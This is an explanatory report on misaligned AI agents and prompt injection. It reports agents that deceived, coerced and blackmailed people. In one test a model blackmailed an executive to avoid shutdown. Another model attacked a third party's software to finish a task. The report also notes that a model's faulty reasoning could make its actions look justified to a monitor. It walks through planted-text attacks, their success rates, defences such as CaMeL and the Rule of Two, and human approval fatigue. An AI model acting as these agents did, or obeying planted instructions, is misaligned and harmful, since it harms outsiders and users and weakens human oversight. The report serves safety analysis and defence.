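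Mythos 5 also used bad arguments to reach the conclusion that let it continue. Most often, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the test, but a human developer who codes with Claude would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

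Compaction may have made the problem worse in the original run. The harness's summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral terms before their experiments. A summary can also preserve a wrong belief while omitting the evidence that might have corrected it.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. In each challenge, the agent could try to break in through a third party's software, although this was not allowed.

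| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
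| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into practical difficulties or expected to, so it might deliver some where attacks are easier. Opus 4.8 usually filled its context window before the test ended, so its attack rate might have been higher in longer runs.

The newest Claude models may have had low rates because they recognised the test. They suspected that they were in a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's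 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, where the task is to attack something, and from models running without their usual filters. An agent that corrects invoices has far less reason to attack anyone. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the findings matter outside testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

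### Pursuing an end against the operator

In all the cases so far, the agent was trying to finish a task someone had given it. An agent could also work against the people who run it, for instance to avoid being replaced.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of June 2025 tested 16 models from several developers for unwanted behaviour. In the best-known scenario, a model controlled the email account of a fictional company. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

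Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had put both the threat and the means of blackmail in a few emails and closed off most other options. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behavior in real deployments. Some of the models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, but that would not necessarily make the result an overestimate. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

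Later events have answered part of the objection. In the MJ Rathbun incident, an agent pressured a real person who stood in its way. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 deceived real people, and nobody had designed the route through the outside project. These cases support the narrower claim that agents will sometimes deceive or coerce people who obstruct a task, though neither shows a model protecting itself from shutdown.

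Anthropic repeated this kind of research in the summer of 2026, testing models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, in simulations. It describes the work as a record of what researchers find when they look for serious misalignment under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Teams of agents

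Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. It attributes much of the difference in behavior to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to check for system-wide safety failures. When a problem came up, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

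Suppose one agent rewrites the invoice code, a second writes the tests and a third releases the result. The new code exposes customers' addresses. The first agent relies on the tests to catch privacy problems, but the second tests only the totals, and the third releases the code because every test has passed. Each agent does its own part without checking whether the whole product is safe to release.

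Srinivasan and colleagues found two measures that reliably brought teams of agents back to the standard of a single agent. One was to make a particular agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system. The other was to have a coordinating agent publish a document setting out the safety requirements. Having the agents criticise one another's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably have the same effect. The two successful measures make responsibility for safety explicit, whereas in a group chat each agent may leave it to the others.

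The gap was not consistently larger or smaller for more capable models. Of the models tested, Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will fix the problems in its team of agents, or that tests of a single agent will predict how a team behaves.

Delegation can also hide the fact that nobody authorised an action. When one agent hands work to another, its instruction appears where a user's request normally would. The second agent, and any check that sees only that agent's session, will treat the task as fully authorised. If the first agent misreads "clean up old branches" as including branches on the server, the second receives a clear order to delete them.

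Agents can end up working together without anyone intending it. During the UK institute's test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

### How serious the problem is now

In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic wrote of models pursuing goals of their own, "We don't currently see this in practice". The post predates the July incident, but the incident doesn't contradict it if the institute is right that Mythos 5 was only trying to solve its challenge. The statement doesn't cover harm that models do while pursuing assigned tasks, though, and the attack on the maintainer's project was no less of a problem for him if the model carried it out to complete its task.

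Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. This makes the models' actions more excusable than those of Mythos 5 in the institute's test. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

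That is reassuring, but the transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, so they are limited evidence about customers' sessions. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked the fourth incident because the search failed to pick up some of the transcripts with internet access. Models' own explanations can mislead a check too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look justified.

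Most companies using agents today are more likely to suffer the kinds of losses in Anthropic's log, such as deleted branches, exposed tokens and changes to a live database, than anything like the UK institute's July incident. The institute says there is no clear indication of such an incident outside testing.

In October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would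 detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a temporary protection, because the length of the tasks agents can complete is growing quickly. When Mythos 5 did not carry out an attack in the institute's simulated challenges, the reasons in its output were mostly practical, such as being unable to create a GitHub account. A more capable model would meet fewer such obstacles.

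## How outsiders can redirect an agent through what it reads

Prompt injection lets an outsider misuse an agent without breaking into any system. The harmful goal comes from the outsider, not from the user or the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the attack takes little effort to repeat because one text planted on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page, and the attacker doesn't have to know who runs those agents.

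### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole context, including the product maker's instructions, the developer's request and the text of a web page, as one sequence of tokens. Harnesses mark where each part begins, and AI companies train models to give less weight to text that comes from tools. However, the marks are also tokens, and the training reduces the risk that a model will obey planted text but does not eliminate it.

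Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models, which are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language.

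The user is usually the victim of prompt injection. Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its own rules.

### From a web page to an unwanted tool call

Suppose the developer with the invoice problem asks an agent to read a web page about rounding rules and summarise it. The agent has one tool that fetches web pages and another that adds events to the developer's calendar. Someone has added a line to the page asking AI assistants to book a lunch.

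On the first turn the model requests the page, and the harness adds its full text, including the line about lunch, to the context. On the second turn the model reads the developer's request and the page together. If it treats the line as part of its job, it requests a new calendar event. The call is valid and the agent is allowed to use the tool, so the harness runs it. On the third turn the model writes an accurate summary of the rounding rules, which ends the loop.

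The software didn't malfunction, and the developer has the summary they asked for, but they also have a lunch in their calendar that the summary doesn't mention. If the agent could read customer records and send email, it could send those records to a stranger in the same three turns.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which participants tried to redirect AI agents and hide that they had done so. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message causes the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for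 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not much more resistant.

Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know either, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often agents are compromised. Newer models have since replaced all of the competition's leading models.

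### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, so much of the practical advice is about limiting what the agent can access if it follows them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

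It is easy to overlook some of the ways an agent can leak data, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the data or offering the user a link to click. A single tool can also combine access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out. GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and could publish changes that exposed the private code. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that for users who combine one company's email tool with another's browser, and Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three capabilities. He has little faith in products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

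Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes things or communicates with the outside

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. A person or another reliable check must validate its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that can delete records but can't send anything out.

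An email assistant normally has all three properties, and removing any one makes it less useful. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it ignores most strangers, including new customers. If it runs in a test environment without the real inbox, it is safe but doesn't help the inbox's owner. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, it is less independent.

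Coding agents have the same difficulty. An agent that repairs the invoice program needs the company's code and the ability to run commands, so it has B and C from the start. It gains A as soon as it reads a public web page or the documentation for someone else's software. For a company's internal coding agent, Meta suggests giving up A by filtering out material from untrusted authors and having people check for anything removed by mistake. An agent can also change its access partway through a session. It might search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

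Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. It doesn't prevent agents' own mistakes, and planted text can still put false statements into an agent's answer. A design that depends on human approval also fails if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Separating the reader from the privileges

A finer-grained approach divides the agent itself, so that the part reading untrusted text can't trigger anything important. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises six such designs from a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

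| Design | How it contains untrusted text | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent triggers actions but never sees their results | Reading web pages, email or files |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the plan in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Any detail that doesn't fit the restricted answer |
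| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles only labels that stand for the results | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a program, and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from | Unplanned steps, and the user's time for writing security policies |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's original wording before the agent answers | Details of the request that might have improved the answer |

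Even the restricted designs can leave an agent open to some attacks. With "plan, then execute", an agent told to email today's schedule to the boss will email nobody else, but a planted calendar entry can still change the email's contents. For coding agents, the paper suggests that a model without tools convert outside documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent would lose the explanations and examples, and Willison wonders whether a malicious instruction could still fit into 30 characters.

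### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the "code, then execute" design and the most fully developed of the six. Willison (2025) describes it as an improvement on his own dual LLM design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a corrected invoice to the customer who complained, using the address in that customer's last message. A privileged model receives only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of Python, to fetch the message, extract an email address from it, and send the invoice to that address.

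An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. It fetches the message and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. To extract the address, it calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. An instruction in the message to delete the customer database has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the quarantined model can't add one.

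In the dual LLM design, a planted line could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the invoice to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter tags every piece of data with its source and with who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the tags. The address came from an untrusted message, so it is untrusted too. Before the agent sends the invoice, the interpreter checks a security policy, which might allow email to known customers but require the user's approval for anyone else.

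Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and notes that users who receive too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. It says that prompt injection is not solved.

### What the separation costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, each model's success rate has a margin of error of up to about nine points either way, but all five models did worse under CaMeL.

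Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before reading any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can make another tool call, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. In several runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different one, which the coordinator's program then used as if it were what had been requested. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write code for results it can't read. *ToolFence* (2026), a study of another defence, also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

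Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures leave out one of its main drawbacks. They don't show how many legitimate actions the policies would block or how many approvals users would have to give. One of the researchers also helped create CaMeL.

The same study found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work in teams, even if each agent runs under CaMeL. One agent read job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinator had the details summarised for a third agent, which sent messages, and put the summary inside its written instruction to that agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as coming from a trusted user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Delegation had given the planted text authority, as it can with a misread request.

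To fix this, the researchers made the coordinator pass instructions and data separately, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. They tested each configuration on 949 cases per model in a benchmark with fixed attacks. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the repaired version.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that benchmark even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made the agent less useful there without preventing any attacks. The researchers warn against concluding that companies don't need CaMeL, since a different attacker might succeed where these attacks failed. With CaMeL, planted text can't add a step to the program, however persuasive it is. But it can still influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows, and the current interpreter sometimes fails to track which data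 is untrusted.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Most products rely on automated checks and models that resist planted text, rather than a strict separation like CaMeL's. The most striking evidence for this approach is a July 2026 evaluation by the testing company Trajectory Labs. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results in August, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode screens what the agent reads and uses a classifier to check the agent's actions.

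Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 137 of 720 (19.03%) in its Full Access mode.

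Zero successes don't mean zero risk. If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If all 720 attempts were independent, this upper bound would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario against the same model are far from independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 4%. Codex's 42 successes in Auto-review mode could likewise have come from as few as five scenarios. Both bounds also hold only if the scenarios resemble the attacks an agent will face.

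The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer models or to auto mode. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attackers who adapt to a defence often do considerably better than fixed tests suggest.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the models stopped nearly all the attacks without it. With all permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

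Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models rather than all of a customer's protections. It also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

### Other tests of the same products

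Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, also from July, includes more demanding tests. In one, an automated attacker practised on 40 coding scenarios with earlier models, then made 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and it got through at least once in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, it would have got through in about 27. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, which is a reason to doubt the 0.4% bound for the Trajectory Labs result.

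The 0.56% figure may reassure a company, but a persistent attacker cares more about the 13 scenarios. Screening the text the agent read reduced the figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up, and they risk detection with each attempt.

Auto mode made a clearer difference in a browser test that Anthropic designed and ran itself. The test used attacks by professional testers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Against Claude Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. Against Opus 5, the success rate fell from 3.7% to zero. By the same calculation as before, no successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

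Claude also did better on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and others. An attacker had an estimated 2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, and a 20% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a competition rather than from Anthropic, but Anthropic published the comparison.

Willison wrote in August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second package before running the tests. Developers install packages to run tests every day, so nothing in the request shows that the second package steals data.

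Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked about 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first treated it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the agent ran harmful code during an ordinary step and never followed planted instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, though it would harm victims just as much as prompt injection. Willison and Rehberger both conclude that a coding agent exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox, with limited network access and no passwords or keys in reach.

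Some jobs also require the agent to take instructions from strangers. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to resolve an issue, which is a problem report that anyone can submit on a public project. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July study by Singh, Yang and Chen in which 66.5% of malicious issues got past every guardrail of three coding products, including Claude Code. This test differs from Trajectory Labs' because the attacker's text is the task itself. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request is of limited help when the request is to do what the issue asks. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the text the agent read determine what it did. If a developer reads the issue first and tells the agent which change to make, the agent has a specific instruction to follow,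 and a check can compare its actions with that instruction.

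## Why people miss dangerous actions when they approve each step

Many defences against mistaken or hijacked agents rely on the user's approval. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have all three risky properties if a person approves its actions, CaMeL can ask before it sends data to an unfamiliar recipient, and Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most commands. These checks work only if people notice the dangerous requests. In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, participants noticed about one in seven.

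### What an approval prompt asks of a person

When the invoice agent wants to run a command in Manual mode, the harness shows the developer the command and waits. To answer well, the developer has to work out what the command will do on their machine and whether they would have asked for it. The text of the command often reveals neither. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to judge. (Some cases involved both.)

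Sometimes a user can recognize a dangerous command only by remembering an earlier one. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and, thirty turns later, ask to attach that folder to a bug report. A user who has forgotten the first request has little reason to refuse the second. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem on top of an old one. Earlier research had found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed apps, and that people accept a consent dialog out of habit if it resembles ones they have seen before.

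Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't necessarily read its requests for approval with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the two reviews cover different things, because an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

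### How approval fatigue sets in

People who must approve many routine actions become less attentive, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic says a developer can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. The company reported in a March post that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and in an August post that they approved 97%.

Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. It is more informative to compare requests with the plans Claude Code can present before it starts. Users rejected 39% of those plans and 3% of individual requests. A plan comes once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user already has opinions about.

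But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and a plan with ten parts gives them more to object to than a single command does. The 39% suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they would spot a dangerous step in one. People may also rely heavily on the agent when they decide bigger questions. In a randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the analysts' choices were less their own than they appeared.

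Reading less can even be a sensible response to a long series of harmless requests. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks AI output for errors and wants to waste as little time as possible, counting the time that missed errors cost later. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds this threshold:

*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Here *κ* is the average time the checker takes to find an error when there is one, *c* is the time lost if the checker misses it, and *R* is the time needed to fix an error the checker finds. When the chance of an error, *q*, is above the threshold *q*†, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†).

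Suppose a dangerous command takes half a minute to recognise and catching it saves 500 minutes. Reading commands is then worthwhile only if the user thinks more than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A new user who thinks one in 200 is dangerous should spend about 48 seconds on each command. After weeks of harmless prompts, the same user may lower that estimate to one in 2,000, and under the model the best choice is then not to read commands at all.

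This reasoning goes wrong when a few commands can do far more damage than the rest. If a command could destroy 50,000 minutes of work, the threshold for reading it is one in 100,000, so the user should still read it. But prompts for harmless and disastrous commands look much alike, and a user who has grown used to the harmless ones will probably approve a disastrous one too. Lijo's only experiment used an AI model as the checker, so it is not evidence about people. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

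Many users go further and switch off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model that reviews the requests, and that users may have little or no control over this model.

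### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

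The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which gives this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so human approval did little to catch what the classifier missed.

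Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so some of the drop may be because testers who approved everything quickly reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

Fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands, failed to recognise these ones as dangerous, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

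The testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem and that showing fewer prompts would only partly solve it. Vendors have already found ways to show fewer. Anthropic reports that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, says that only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user. If software lets the harmless requests through, a prompt also becomes a sign that something is unusual, which gives the user a better reason to read it.

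With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the figure applies to developers at work. Developers working on their own projects would bear the consequences of a mistake and know which commands are out of place, so they might catch more. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. If developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss about six in ten.

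The comparison may also make the classifier look better than it is. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many overeager actions look like reasonable problem-solving. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions refused) for either the people or the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic also sells the product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Willison found it easy to believe that constant approvals don't keep people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the harmful actions would still have got past auto mode.

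The study measured how typical users behave rather than how well a careful reviewer could do. In its March post, Anthropic had said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users may not need to approve each action if they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, which measured how people use Claude Code, offers some support for this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (Turns here are whole stretches of work, typically about 45 seconds long.)

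Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request instead of interrupting it, an option they lose when they switch off approvals. Interruptions would therefore rise as people stopped approving each action, even if they caught no more problems than before.

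Experience may not be the cause either. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to give the agent more freedom from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could be because staff were watching less or because the agent needed less correction.

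Neither this study nor the tester study shows what share of dangerous actions people catch by monitoring. Monitoring also comes too late for some actions. For example, a user who sees that an email has gone to the wrong customer can't recall it.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. If each call independently had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service.

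A person who had to approve only the irreversible actions would see about one in 125 requests, which is few enough to read carefully. But irreversible actions are hard to identify. Claude judged each call separately and knew little about the customer's wider systems, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The invoice agent's harness would have to determine whether a database was live or a test copy before it could determine whether approval was needed.

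The agent can also pause on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that it may not have asked at the right moments. Auto mode, the default since August, encourages the model to ask fewer of these questions, so making it the default reduced this kind of oversight as well as step-by-step approval.

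Anthropic concluded from the February study that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its later tester study supports it. The evidence for replacing approval with monitoring is much weaker, because so far it covers how often people interrupt agents but not what they catch.

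### The limit on review capacity

Monitoring and approval both take people's time, which does not grow with the agents' output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the minutes it takes to review one properly, and *C* is the minutes reviewers have in that period. If a team's agents produce 60 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the team needs 900 reviewer minutes a day. If its reviewers have only 360, they can properly review 40% of the changes.

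The team could read 24 changes properly and skip 36, or spend six minutes on each of the 60. Lijo's model assumes that the chance of finding a fault within *t* minutes is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*κ*</sup>, where *κ* is the average time needed to find one, so each extra minute on the same change finds less than the one before. If *κ* is ten minutes, reading 24 randomly chosen changes properly would catch 31% of all faults, and skimming all 60 would catch 45%. But if the team could pick out 24 risky changes that contained 80% of the faults, reading those properly would catch 62%. Skimming would also do worse than the model predicts if reviewers needed the first few minutes just to understand a change.

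If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which they fall behind. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to patent offices, courts and journals, which anyone can flood with submissions. A company can stay within the limit by running fewer agents, but it then gives up some of the output it bought them for. Naito also cites evidence that when patent examiners have fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

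### A company that set out to double its output

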